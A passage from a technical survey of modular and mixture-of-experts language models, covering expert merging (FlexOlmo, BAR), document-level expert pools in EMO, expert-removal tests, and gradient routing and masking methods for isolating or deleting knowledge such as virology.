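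Their experiment used a very small model, and how much specialization is too much depends on how the models are joined. Some methods average the specialists' parameters into one network, leaving no separate experts. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) compares training lengths for such methods. Simple averaging worked best when specialists had trained for between a quarter and all of the optimal time for their own domain. Methods that first discard many of the parameter changes worked best when specialists had trained for two to five times the optimal time.

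How well specialists merge also depends on their training data. In *Mixture-Trained Merging for Unified Multi-Objective Models* (2026), giving more weight to a specialist trained only on code lowered accuracy on a mathematics test from about 85 percent to below 50. Models trained on mixtures of the two domains combined well across a wide range of weights, but they were less specialized before merging. In *Learning Not To Interfere*, Ramesh, Stoica and colleagues (2026) instead train each finished specialist further before merging, so that it keeps its own predictions in its domain and copies the original pretrained model's predictions everywhere else.

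### A frozen model as a common reference

FlexOlmo prevents this drift during the specialists' own training. Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, designed it for organizations that want to contribute to a model without sharing their data. Each organization receives the same public model, which has 7 billion parameters, and does the following:

1. It makes two copies of the feed-forward network in each layer, which serve as two experts.
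2. It freezes one copy, along with the attention layers and all the other common parts.
3. It trains the second copy on its own data, together with a router row for that expert. The row starts as an average embedding of the organization's documents.

Each new expert trains alongside the frozen public expert, so it has to produce outputs that combine well with the public expert's. All the organizations use the same public expert, which also makes their experts more compatible with each other. A developer joins the experts by placing them side by side and stacking their router rows. This requires no joint training, though the developer can tune the router on public text that resembles the private data.

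The first tests combined the public expert with experts for mathematics, code and educational text. The average in this table covers 24 tasks, and the separate specialists are ordinary dense models trained on the same data:

| Model | Mathematics | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 8.1 | 1.0 | 36.9 |
| Separate mathematics specialist | 50.4 | 18.1 | 42.5 |
| Separate code specialist | 6.0 | 22.4 | 27.5 |
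| Joined, experts trained without the frozen partner | 19.3 | 10.3 | 38.8 |
| Joined, with the frozen partner | 51.5 | 18.2 | 46.7 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, same compute | 49.4 | 22.2 | 46.3 |
| Ordinary mixture of experts, twice the compute | 53.4 | 27.0 | 51.5 |

The joined model lost most of the mathematics specialist's ability without the frozen partner. With it, the model matched that specialist and did about as well overall as a jointly trained model that used the same compute. Joint training on all the data was still better, but it needed twice the compute and access to everyone's data.

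A FlexOlmo expert is easy to remove because no other part of the model has learned from its data. Methods that train removable modules in one shared run need gradient masks to get a similar separation. When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from a larger version with eight experts, news writing got worse and other tasks hardly changed.

But removing what a model learned from certain data does not necessarily remove the related ability. The public model's training data excluded text classified as news, yet it scored 76.0 on news writing, compared with 80.7 for the complete model. Domains also overlap. The separate mathematics specialist scored 18.1 on code, not far below the code specialist's 22.4, so a joined model that lost its code expert but kept its mathematics expert could probably still write some code.

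### From pretraining to post-training

FlexOlmo's experts learn by predicting text, as in pretraining. AI assistants then go through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions, use tools and refuse harmful requests. It usually combines supervised fine-tuning on example answers with reinforcement learning. Morrison, Adhikesaven and colleagues (2026) found in *Train Separately, Merge Together* that FlexOlmo's training method failed when used for post-training.

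Freezing the shared layers caused the failure. Tool use requires new tokens that mark function calls, and a model can't learn them if its embeddings and output layer are frozen. The tool-use expert scored 20.3, barely above the 19.6 of a model with no tool training. With both layers unfrozen, it scored 46.4. In reinforcement learning on mathematics, the reward stayed flat until the attention layers were unfrozen as well.

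Their method, BAR (Branch-Adapt-Route), therefore unfreezes the common layers in stages. An "anchor" expert, which preserves the original model's feed-forward networks, stays frozen throughout. The common layers are all frozen during mid-training, when the new expert trains on large amounts of text from its domain. Supervised fine-tuning then updates the embeddings and output layer along with the expert, and reinforcement learning updates all the common layers. After training the experts separately, Morrison and colleagues average the common layers, which now differ between experts. They then train only the router, using 5 percent of the fine-tuning data.

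They added four experts to a model with 7 billion parameters. The overall score is the average of seven categories, including three for general abilities:

| Model | Overall | Mathematics | Code | Tool use | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.3 | 23.6 | 11.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 |
| Each category's specialist before joining | – | 55.8 | 50.4 | 46.4 | 94.6 |
| BAR | 49.1 | 56.2 | 49.9 | 45.6 | 94.0 |
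| Branch-Train-MiX with router training | 46.7 | 62.1 | 32.1 | 47.9 | 93.9 |
| Retraining without mid-training | 47.8 | 48.7 | 43.6 | 45.3 | 92.8 |
| Retraining with mid-training | 50.5 | 55.9 | 59.6 | 45.9 | 90.4 |

The joined model kept all four skills almost intact. BAR came close to full retraining overall but was about 10 points worse at code. BAR had one advantage in this comparison, because it uses far more parameters per token than the retrained models, which are dense. Averaging all the parameters of specialists that had gone through mid-training produced a nearly useless model, with an overall score of 6.5.

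Morrison and colleagues also added the experts one at a time. Adding the code expert to a model with only the mathematics expert raised the code score from 20.2 to 48.1. Adding the tool-use expert raised the tool-use score from 19.9 to 45.8. The model depended on these two experts for most of its ability in their domains. The safety expert mattered less, raising the safety score from 74.9 to 94.0. Replacing an early code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points and changed no other category's score by more than 2.

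However, BAR weakens the separation that FlexOlmo guarantees. Reinforcement learning on mathematics changes the attention layers, and averaging those layers then passes part of the changes to every expert's domain. If a developer later deletes the mathematics expert, the averaged layers still contain changes from its training.

BAR's good scores also depend on running nearly all of its experts. The complete model runs all five on every token, so the router controls only their weights. With four active experts, the mathematics score was 55.1, but with three it fell to 19.5. With two, it was 23.4, although the mathematics expert and the anchor had scored 55.8 as a two-expert model before they were joined with the others. The router therefore did not reliably select the right pair.

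### What each method keeps and costs

Specialists can also be kept complete, including their attention layers. *MixtureKit* (Chamma, El Herraoui and Shang, 2025) describes one such method, Branch-Train-Stitch, which freezes all the specialists and a central model and trains only small connecting layers that pass hidden states between them. The drawback is that all the complete models have to fit in memory.

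BAR saves the most compute when a developer adds domains over time. If each domain takes one unit of compute to train, adding k domains one by one with full retraining takes 1 + 2 + … + k = k(k + 1)/2 units. BAR takes k units plus a little router training each time, so four domains take about 4 units instead of 10. But changing the anchor means retraining every expert.

The methods below used different models and tests, so their scores can't be compared between rows.

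| Method | Frozen | Trained after joining | What remained | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch-Train-MiX | Nothing | Everything, on 80 billion tokens | Most of the specialists' gains, but routing followed domains only partly | 23% of the added compute went to the joint stage |
| Nexus | Nothing | Everything, on about 40 billion tokens | Each specialist got the largest share of its own domain | A new expert needs up to 1 billion tokens of further joint training |
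| Branch-Train-Stitch | All the complete models | Connecting layers | The specialists' parameters, unchanged | Memory for every complete model |
| FlexOlmo | Public expert and common layers throughout, new experts after joining | Nothing, or only the router | Mathematics fully, code partly | 50 billion tokens per expert, and 20 of 37 billion parameters active |
| BAR | Anchor throughout, everything except the router after joining | Router, on 5% of the fine-tuning data | Each specialist's score to within 1 point | Four or five experts active on every token |
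| Full retraining | Nothing | Everything (no joining step) | No separate experts | Every update repeats training on all domains |

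## Restricting which experts an input may use

FlexOlmo and BAR keep specialists separate by training them in different runs. Developers can also train all the experts in one run but limit which of them each input may use. An expert gets no gradient from inputs that never reach it, so this limit also restricts which inputs it can learn from. The attention layers, the embeddings and any shared experts still learn from every input.

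### Assigning experts by label

The simplest way to restrict which experts an input may use is to label the training text. In *DEMix Layers*, Gururangan, Lewis and colleagues (2021) trained language models on text from eight sources, including medical papers, US court opinions and Reddit comments. They replaced every feed-forward network with eight experts, one per source. Training needed no router, because every token of a medical paper went to the medical expert.

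The labels helped small models most. At the size of a dense model with 125 million parameters, average perplexity was 18.4, compared with 19.9 for a dense model that saw equal amounts of text from each source. At 1.3 billion parameters, the dense model was slightly better, at 13.6 compared with 13.8. The larger DEMix model did worst, relative to a dense model, on general web text, news and Reddit, which overlap with other sources. Gururangan and colleagues therefore blended the experts at test time, with weights from Bayes' rule:

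P(source | text so far) ∝ P(text so far | source) × P(source)

On Reddit comments, this gave the Reddit expert a weight of about 80 percent, the web expert 11 percent and the news expert 8 percent. Blending lowered the larger model's average perplexity to 13.4.

They also ran a removal test on the smaller model. They disabled one expert at a time and compared the result with a model that had never trained on that source and had trained on old books instead. The table gives perplexity on the source in question:

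| Source | All experts | Its expert removed | Never trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court opinions | 8.9 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
| Medical papers | 12.4 | 18.6 | 21.9 |
| Web text | 20.9 | 27.3 | 25.4 |
| Average of all eight | 18.2 | 28.5 | 30.6 |

Removing an expert usually had nearly the same effect as never training on its source, but some learning survived. Removing the medical expert undid about 71 percent of the benefit of training on medical papers, measured in loss instead of perplexity. The rest was probably in the attention layers and embeddings, which had also learned from those papers. Gururangan and colleagues warn that because of these shared parts, removing an expert does not guarantee that the model has forgotten the content. Removing the web text expert, however, left the model worse at web text than the comparison model that had never trained on it, perhaps because the comparison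 model's training on books helped.

*Lifting the Curse of Multilinguality by Pre-training Modular Transformers* (Pfeiffer, Goyal and colleagues, 2022) labels each input by its language. In its model, X-MOD, all languages share the attention and feed-forward layers, which are followed by a small module for each language. The shared part has 270 million parameters, and each language adds 7 million. The researchers also trained a comparison model with one such module for all languages. It got worse as they added languages, even when they trained it on the same amount of text in each one, while X-MOD held steady or improved. With 60 languages, X-MOD scored 62.8 at recognising names in text, compared with 58.8 for the other model.

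X-MOD's language modules are interchangeable. Pfeiffer and colleagues froze the English modules, trained the shared layers on a task in English, and then replaced the English modules with another language's. The model could then do the task in that language, so the shared layers must have been able to use the outputs of both sets of modules.

They also added new languages later by freezing the common layers and training only new modules and embeddings. On a test of logical inference, the model did as well in these languages as in those it had trained on from the start. This suggests that if a developer deleted a language's modules, someone with enough text could probably restore the language by training a small number of parameters.

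### One pool of experts per document

Labels require someone to choose the subjects in advance and sort the training text. EMO, the model that Wang and colleagues released in May 2026, uses only the boundaries between documents. A document is usually about one subject, so they make all its tokens choose from the same small pool of experts. During training, each layer does the following:

1. The router computes its usual softmax weights pₜ for every token t in the document.
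2. The layer averages these weights over all T tokens and keeps the d experts with the highest averages. These form the document's pool, D.
3. For each token, the layer sets the weights outside the pool to zero and rescales the others so that they add up to one.
4. Each token goes to the k experts with the highest remaining weights. One shared expert also processes every token.

In symbols, with p̂ₜ(i) as the new weight of expert i,

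D = the d experts with the highest (1/T) Σₜ pₜ(i)

p̂ₜ(i) = pₜ(i) / Σ_{j∈D} pₜ(j) if i is in D, and 0 otherwise

Suppose a layer has five routed experts, a pool size of three and two active experts per token. For a very short biology document, the router produces these weights:

| Token | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Expert 4 | Expert 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
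| "enzyme" | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "binds" | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.18 |

The pool consists of experts 1, 2 and 5. A standard layer would send "the" to experts 5 and 4, but expert 4 is outside the pool. The weights of "the" inside the pool add up to 0.65. After rescaling, they are 0.15 for expert 1, 0.23 for expert 2 and 0.62 for expert 5, so the token goes to experts 5 and 2. "Enzyme" and "binds" go to experts 1 and 2, as they would in a standard layer.

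In a standard model, one expert could come to process "the" in every kind of text. In EMO, an expert can process "the" only in documents whose pool includes that expert. The pool for a biology document has to handle grammatical words as well as technical terms, which makes it harder for experts to specialize in one type of word.

The pool size d determines how strict this is. If d equals k, every token in a document uses the same experts, and if d equals the number of routed experts, the layer is a standard one. Wang and colleagues first fixed d at 32, but the model then worked well only with about 32 experts. They therefore drew a new d at random for each document, anywhere from 8 to all 127 routed experts. The table gives accuracy on the MMLU exam, in percent, after training on 130 billion tokens:

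| Experts kept per layer at test time | Trained with d = 32 | Trained with random d |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 29.6 | 33.7 |
| 16 | 34.4 | 36.4 |
| 32 | 36.6 | 37.0 |
| 64 | 35.6 | 37.7 |
| 128 | 33.6 | 38.1 |

With a fixed pool size d, the complete model did worse than a subset containing a quarter of its experts. Randomizing the pool size solved this problem and also improved the small subsets. The average pool then contains 67 or 68 experts, so a typical document can still use about half of the experts in the layer.

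Training was unstable at first because load balancing over small batches conflicts with these pools. Wang and colleagues stabilized it by balancing the load over many documents at once, as Qiu and colleagues had proposed.

### The complete model and its subsets

EMO has 14 billion parameters, of which about 1 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 128 experts, including the shared one, and activates eight per token. Wang and colleagues trained EMO on 1 trillion tokens, followed by a final stage of 50 billion. They trained a standard model with the same architecture on the same data, so the two differ only in the training method. With all their experts, the models scored as follows, in percent:

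| Test | Standard model | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| Nine multiple-choice tests | 63.9 | 63.1 |
| Five tests with written answers | 59.7 | 57.9 |
| MMLU | 42.4 | 42.8 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | 19.3 | 18.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 13.9 | 12.0 |

EMO scored lower than the standard model on four of the five lines, and on the same four in the shorter runs of 130 billion tokens. The restriction therefore probably lowers performance slightly, although Wang and colleagues describe EMO as matching the standard model. Both models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and the effect could be different at that scale.

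In the main test, the isolation test described earlier, Wang and colleagues kept only the experts most relevant to a subject, chosen by the average weight the router gave them on sample questions. With a quarter of the experts left, the standard model lost about 10 percentage points and EMO lost about 1. With an eighth left, the standard model lost about 15 and EMO about 3. A 15-point loss would reduce the standard model's MMLU score to about 27 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing among four options.

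A single sample question was enough to choose the experts if the prompt also contained a few solved examples. When Wang and colleagues kept random experts instead, accuracy quickly fell to the level of guessing. For GSM8K, they also trained the subsets further. A subset with 16 experts per layer then scored 28.3 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for the complete model after the same training.

These averages leave out MMLU's "other" category, which collects subjects that fit nowhere else. In the 130-billion-token runs, EMO's subsets usually matched or beat models of the same size trained from scratch, but they did worse on this category. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that EMO's abilities are localized, since a mixed category would need experts from many groups. The result also means that EMO's small subsets are poor general-purpose models.

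The constraint works best if training includes it from the start, but it also has an effect when it comes late. Wang and colleagues took the standard model after 1 trillion tokens and applied the document pools only in the final 50 billion. The MMLU scores, in percent, were:

| Experts kept per layer | Pools throughout | Pools only in the final stage |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 42.8 | 42.3 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 41.3 |
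| 32 | 41.4 | 38.8 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 35.4 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 32.1 |

With 32 experts, the model with late pools lost 3.5 points, compared with 1.4 for EMO and 10 for the standard model. A stage about 5 percent as long as the main training therefore produced most of the benefit. This is a little surprising because Qiu and colleagues found that changing load balancing late helped less than changing it early. The result suggests that developers could make some existing models more modular without starting again.

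### Topics instead of types of word

Wang and colleagues sorted the first 100 tokens of each of 12,000 documents into 32 clusters by how the router had weighted the experts for each token. A language model then wrote a short description of each cluster. In the standard model, the clusters were mostly types of word, such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles. In EMO, they were topics, such as health, US politics, and film and music. Nearly all the tokens of a health article fell into EMO's health cluster, while the standard model scattered them over many clusters.

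Part of this difference follows from the method, since EMO's training forces all tokens in a document to use the same experts. It is more informative that different documents on the same topic came to use similar experts, although training included no topic labels. Wang and colleagues checked this on 20 million web documents from 24 labelled domains. In the standard model, expert use in most pairs of domains had a cosine similarity above 0.6. In EMO, the similarity was usually below 0.4, especially in later layers, and related domains were more alike than unrelated ones. The early layers of both models separated domains only weakly, so an engineer removing a topic's experts would find few early ones used for that topic alone.

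These tests measure which experts the model uses, and the subset scores support them by testing a group of experts in isolation. If a group processes mostly health text and can still answer health questions without the other experts, the two results together are better evidence of specialization than either alone.

Wang and colleagues also took a subset with 32 experts per layer, trained it further by itself, and put its experts back into the complete model in place of the originals. The complete model improved but did not perform as well as the subset alone, possibly because its tokens could also go to experts that had no further training. Wang and colleagues call this test preliminary. For the maker of the laboratory assistant, who wants to repair one part without rechecking the others, it would matter more whether scores on unrelated subjects stayed the same.

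### Rewarding a clear choice of module

ModuleFormer is an earlier attempt to get modularity from unlabelled text. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ModuleFormer*, divided both the attention and feed-forward layers into modules and replaced the usual balancing loss with one based on mutual information between tokens and modules:

L_MI = −H(m) + average over tokens of H(m | x)

H is entropy, which is high when weight is spread evenly. The first term favours equal use of the modules over a whole batch, and the second favours concentrating each token's weight on one module. With four modules, the lowest possible loss is −2 bits, reached when all four are used equally and every token puts all its weight on one of them. If every token weights all four equally, the loss is −2 + 2 = 0.

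Shen and colleagues compared this with a standard balancing loss and found that different domains used more distinct sets of experts. They then further trained a 4-billion-parameter model on Python code, adding a loss that lowers H(m) and so concentrates the work in fewer modules. They could then remove 40 to 50 percent of the parameters without lowering the model's programming score. Removing whole layers instead gave worse results. They did not compare their method with removing experts from a standard mixture of experts.

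Wang and colleagues tried to reproduce ModuleFormer and found that it did no better than standard models. Its performance dropped sharply when fewer than 40 percent of the experts remained, which agrees with Shen and colleagues' own results. A possible reason is that the formula contains nothing about documents or topics, so a layer that sends all prepositions to one module can have the same loss as a layer that sends all biology text there. EMO's pools favour grouping by topic.

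Another of Shen and colleagues' experiments shows that freezing modules does not fully protect what they do. They added new modules to a trained model and trained only these, together with their router rows, on Vietnamese text. Accuracy on a test of factual knowledge, in percent, changed as follows:

| Model | English | Vietnamese |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 80.9 | 58.4 |
| With new modules | 74.5 | 68.0 |
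| With new modules and a penalty on large router rows | 78.7 | 63.0 |

Performance on English got worse even though the old modules were frozen, because the router now sent some English text to the new ones. The penalty made this less common but also reduced the gain in Vietnamese.

The image classifiers in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (August 2026) use a similar loss and also keep only the module with the strongest response active on the forward path. The main experiment divided one layer of 512 neurons into four modules. The mutual information between an image's class and the selected module was 0.65, compared with 0.04 for an ordinary network divided the same way. The maximum for four modules is ln 4, or about 1.39.

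Limiting how many modules are active during training matters as well as the loss. When all the modules were active, they specialized too but came to depend on one another. When only one was active, the modules learned to work alone, and the network did better with one than with all of them. In a version with two divided layers, accuracy was 59.4 percent with one active module per layer and 36.2 percent with all of them.

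The paper also includes a removal test on a network with two divided layers. Each class belongs to the module that its images use most often. The table gives the fall in accuracy, in percentage points, when one module is missing:

| Network and layer | Classes that belong to the module | Other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Competing modules, earlier layer | 22.4 | 11.4 |
| Competing modules, later layer | 27.3 | 9.2 |
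| Ordinary network, earlier layer | 32.2 | 21.6 |
| Ordinary network, later layer | 19.9 | 13.1 |

In the later layer, removing a module harmed its own classes three times as much as other classes. In the earlier layer, the difference was about 11 points, almost the same as for arbitrary blocks of an ordinary network. So the modules were partly specialized, but removing any of them also considerably harmed other classes.

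### Keeping experts and removing them

EMO's subset test measures how well a group of experts handles a subject without the other experts, but not what else the group can do. A group that answers biology questions well may also be good at chemistry or law, so a developer who wants a narrow biology model would have to test it on those subjects too.

EMO's subsets must overlap. Wang and colleagues divided MMLU into 16 subject areas, not counting "other", and chose 32 of the 128 experts in each layer for each subject. An expert therefore belongs to four subsets on average, so deleting the biology subset would also remove experts that other subjects use.

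Good performance from a subset of experts also does not show that the rest of the model lacks the same ability. Neural networks can learn the same thing twice, as Csordás and colleagues found with addition. Small random subsets of EMO's experts performed poorly, which suggests that biology knowledge is not available everywhere in the model. But deleting the biology subset would still leave the attention layers and 96 experts per layer, including those that ranked just below the cut-off. As future work, Wang and colleagues suggest that developers could switch off experts for gambling or adult content, or make biomedical knowledge available only to some users. They did not test these ideas.

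In *How Modular Is a Frontier Mixture-of-Experts?*, Salomone, Gandhi and Asaria (2026) ran a removal test on Command A+, a standard open model with 218 billion parameters and 128 routed experts per layer. They used routing to pick groups of 16 experts for Arabic, Chinese, Spanish, mathematics, code and general reasoning. They decided in advance to count a group as a module if deleting it harmed its own area more than deleting 16 random experts did, and harmed every other area at most a third as much as its own.

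Only the Arabic group clearly passed. Deleting it raised the loss on Arabic text by 1.80, which increased perplexity about sixfold, and the largest side effect was a rise of 0.43 on English. The Spanish group looked selective on one collection of texts, but on another, deleting it harmed Arabic enough to put the Spanish group right at the limit. Deleting the mathematics group lowered scores by 16 points on a mathematics test and 11 points on a general exam, though these tests had only 25 and 80 questions. Salomone and colleagues suggest that Arabic is easier to separate because its script and vocabulary are distinct, while mathematics and general reasoning share some computations.

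Deleting the code group made the text of programming problems much harder for the model to predict, raising the loss by 1.29, yet the model solved as many of 60 problems as before. The sample is too small to rule out a modest decline, but a developer trying to remove the model's ability to program could have wrongly concluded from the loss alone that it was gone.

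## Restricting which parameters an input may update

DEMix and EMO limit which experts process a document, so the other experts neither help predict its text nor learn from it. Developers can also restrict only which parameters learn from a document. Backpropagation computes the gradient after the model has made its prediction, and the training program can discard parts of that gradient before updating any parameters. The whole network can then help predict a biology text while only one module learns from it.

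Suppose a general part and a biology part add their outputs, which are 0.6 and 0.1 on a biology example with a target of 1. The gradient of the squared error is −2 × (1 − 0.7) = −0.6 for both outputs. With a step size of 0.25, ordinary training raises each output by 0.15, to 0.75 and 0.25, which add up to 1. If the program discards the general part's gradient, only the biology part changes, and its output rises to 0.4 over several steps, which also brings the total to 1. Deleting the biology part then leaves an output of 0.6, as if the general part had never trained on this example. Deleting it after ordinary training would leave 0.75.

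### Gradient routing

Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, turned this idea into a general method. It gives every connection in the backward pass a weight α, which can differ from one training example to the next. If G(v) is the gradient on some value v inside the network, and u stands for each value that the network computes directly from v, then

G(v) = Σᵤ α(v, u) · G(u) · ∂u/∂v

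When every α is 1, the method is ordinary backpropagation. An α of 0 blocks the gradient along that connection but doesn't change the forward pass. The set of α values for an example is called its mask. In most of the experiments, the mask contained only zeros and ones and depended on a simple label.

Cloud and colleagues trained a network to compress images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers and reconstruct the images from them. They let the digits 0 to 4 update the network only through the first 16 numbers, and the digits 5 to 9 only through the second 16. They also penalized large values in these numbers. A separate decoder that received only the second 16 numbers could reconstruct 5 to 9, but it produced nearly the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. A code learned from five of the digits normally works well for the other five too, so this separation does not happen by itself.

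The method can also separate behaviors. Cloud and colleagues trained an agent with two experts to move around a small grid that contained a diamond and a ghost. In episodes where the training program could detect which of the two the agent had reached, it updated only the matching expert. In the others, it updated both as usual. When only 5 percent of the goal squares were observable, the diamond expert by itself performed about as well as agents trained by other methods with six times as much observation. An agent trained with ordinary rewards learned to avoid the ghost when it was observable and to seek it out when it was not.

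### Absorption

Labels for a sensitive topic are never complete, so it matters what happens to unlabelled examples. Cloud and colleagues found a first clue in a language model with 303 million parameters. Whenever the next token was "California", they let the gradient in layers 6 to 18 pass through only one of the numbers in the hidden state. After training, that number was most closely associated with "California", but also with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", although the researchers had never restricted the gradient for those words.

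They call this effect absorption: unlabelled examples of a topic also tend to update the module already assigned to it. Their proposed explanation has three steps:

1. Labelled examples create useful features in the module.
2. Those features also help to predict related examples that have no label.
3. The remaining error on those examples is smaller, so the rest of the network has less reason to learn the same features.

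In the numerical example, the biology part now outputs 0.4. On a similar example without a label, the two parts together output 1, so the gradient is zero and the general part learns nothing. If the biology part did not run, the output would be 0.6, and the general part would get a gradient of −0.8 and learn the biology itself. Absorption therefore works only if the module also runs on unlabelled text.

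Cloud and colleagues trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from those that mention forests or trees, which made up a fifth of the data. Using gradient routing, they added extra neurons, made the labelled forest stories update mainly those neurons, and deleted the neurons after training. When some forest stories had no label, this raised the loss on forest stories more than leaving the labelled ones out of the training data did. In a DEMix version, only the general expert processed the unlabelled forest stories, and deleting the forest expert improved predictions on forest stories unless all of them had been labelled. With gradient routing, however, the model got worse at other stories as Cloud and colleagues applied the masks to more of the data.

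Cloud and colleagues also tested a model with 0.7 billion parameters, assigning 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on text about hazardous biology and by 1.94 on general web text, so the rest of the network had come to depend on them. After some retraining on web text and an attempt to restore the model's knowledge of virology, the loss was 0.18 above its original level on the biology text and 0.03 above it on web text. With the 20 tokens left out of the calculation, the increase on the biology text was still 0.17, so the deletion had affected more than those words.

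### Selective gradient masking

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, changed the method in two ways. First, they mask the gradients of parameters. Cloud and colleagues had blocked gradients at the outputs of layers, which also alters the corrections that reach earlier layers and leaves some weights outside the module free to learn from the target topic. Shilov and colleagues compute every gradient normally and set the unwanted ones to zero just before the update. Second, they switch the module off while the network trains on text that is clearly about something else. The method, called selective gradient masking (SGTM), treats three kinds of text differently:

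| Training text | Forward pass | Backward pass | What learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the target topic | Whole network runs | Program sets the general parameters' gradients to zero | Module only |
| Labelled as another topic | Module is off | Ordinary | General parameters only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network runs | Ordinary | Both |

Switching the module off for other topics trains the general parameters to work without it, which should prevent the kind of damage that followed the virology deletion. Running the whole network on unlabelled text allows absorption.

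Shilov and colleagues first tried to remove Spanish from a model with 64 million parameters, trained on children's stories in English and Spanish. The module had one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. To imitate an imperfect classifier, they left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. Whenever any Spanish was unlabelled, deleting the module raised the loss on Spanish more than filtering the labelled Spanish out of the training data did. With 1 percent unlabelled, SGTM removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter. Its English was slightly worse, about equal to the filtered model's 80 percent of the way through training.

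### Measuring spillover

Spillover is knowledge meant for one module that ends up in parameters outside it. Shilov and colleagues, who call it leakage, express it as a ratio:

spillover = (Spanish tokens that give an ordinary model the same loss on Spanish) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in the SGTM run)

In one run, the model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. With the module deleted, it predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. The ratio of the second number to the first, called the spillover, was about 0.007. For filtering, the spillover is 1 by definition, because the whole network learns from every Spanish token that the filter misses.

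In the model with 64 million parameters, spillover stayed between 0.005 and 0.02 when up to 40 percent of the Spanish was unlabelled. Spillover fell consistently as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which Shilov and colleagues take as a sign that the method may work better at larger scale.

But the trend covers only a factor of eight, and Spanish is an easy case because so many of its words never occur in English. The spillover figures may also be too low, because deleting a module can make some tokens artificially improbable, which raises the loss even if the model still has the knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their main results but left the correction out of the spillover measurements to simplify comparisons between model sizes.

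Shilov and colleagues also tested for absorption directly by measuring how much each part of a trained model would change in response to new stories without masks. Spanish stories would mainly update the module and English stories the general parameters, as expected if absorption occurs. But the general parameters would change by similar amounts for either language, so the size of the updates cannot fully explain why so little Spanish ended up in them. The researchers suspect that the direction of the updates matters too.

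### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Biology is harder to separate from the rest of an encyclopedia than Spanish is from English. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on Wikipedia, using labels from Wikipedia's topic classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7 percent of the text. The researchers compared SGTM with a weak filter, which removed only the biology articles, and a strict filter, which also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

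The table shows how much less compute an ordinary model would need to reach the same loss. A penalty of 95 percent means the model is only as good as an ordinary model that has completed 5 percent of its training.

| Method | Biology | Related subjects | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| SGTM, module deleted | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

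SGTM removed slightly more knowledge of biology than either filter. It kept more knowledge of related subjects than the strict filter but less than the weak one. Its loss of general knowledge was equivalent to losing up to 6 percent of the training compute, while the filtered models gained general knowledge because the compute saved by filtering was used to train them on more general text. Removing articles about war and the military produced similar results.

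Shilov and colleagues also measured how much biology text each model had to be trained on before its loss on biology matched that of an unfiltered model. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens, and the weakly filtered model needed 85 million. A model treated with RMU, a method that disrupts a finished model's internal representations of a topic, needed only 13 million. Part of the SGTM model's resistance to relearning could come from its slightly poorer general knowledge. It took about as long to recover as a weakly filtered model with equal general knowledge, but its loss fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the biology was only superficially removed.

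The strict separation also made the complete model bad at biology. Its penalty on biology was 85 percent even before deletion, probably because a small module had to learn nearly all the biology. Such a model is of little use to a developer who wants a capable version for trusted users. Shilov and colleagues therefore tried a larger module and let biology text also update the embeddings and some feed-forward output weights. The penalty on biology was then 30 percent before deletion and 88 percent after.

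### One module per domain

SGTM was designed to remove a single topic. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, describe a method for several, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Each layer keeps a large feed-forward network, the core, and gains one small network for every sensitive domain. Its output is

y = C(x) + Σᵢ mᵢ Eᵢ(x)

where C is the core, Eᵢ is the module for domain i, and mᵢ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off. There is no learned router, so the text's label sets the switches during training and the developer sets them afterwards.

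The core and the virology module both run on virology text. The text always updates the module, but it updates the core and the other common parameters only with a certain probability. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the simplest version, in which virology text never updates the common parameters. In the main experiment, half of the virology batches updated them.

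Roland and colleagues measure performance with a compute ratio. A ratio of 1 means that a model predicts a domain as well as an ordinary model trained on all the data, and 0.5 means that it does as well as that model did halfway through training. In a small model of children's stories, they changed how often text from the separated topics updated the common parameters:

| | Never | Always |
|---|---|---|
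| General stories | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Topics with their module on | 0.88 | 1.04 |
| Topics with their module off | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| The same topics after relearning | 0.78 | 0.97 |

More shared learning made the whole model better but weakened the separation, and developers have to choose a point in between.

Another setting controls how often a random module runs while the model trains on general text. When no module ever ran on general text, the performance ratio on general stories was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on, because the modules had never learned to handle it. When a module always ran, the ratio with all modules off fell to 0.79 because the core had come to depend on an active module, which is another case of co-adaptation. Intermediate settings avoided most of this, and the ratio was about 0.93 both with all modules off and with one on.

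### Comparison with filtering and LoRA

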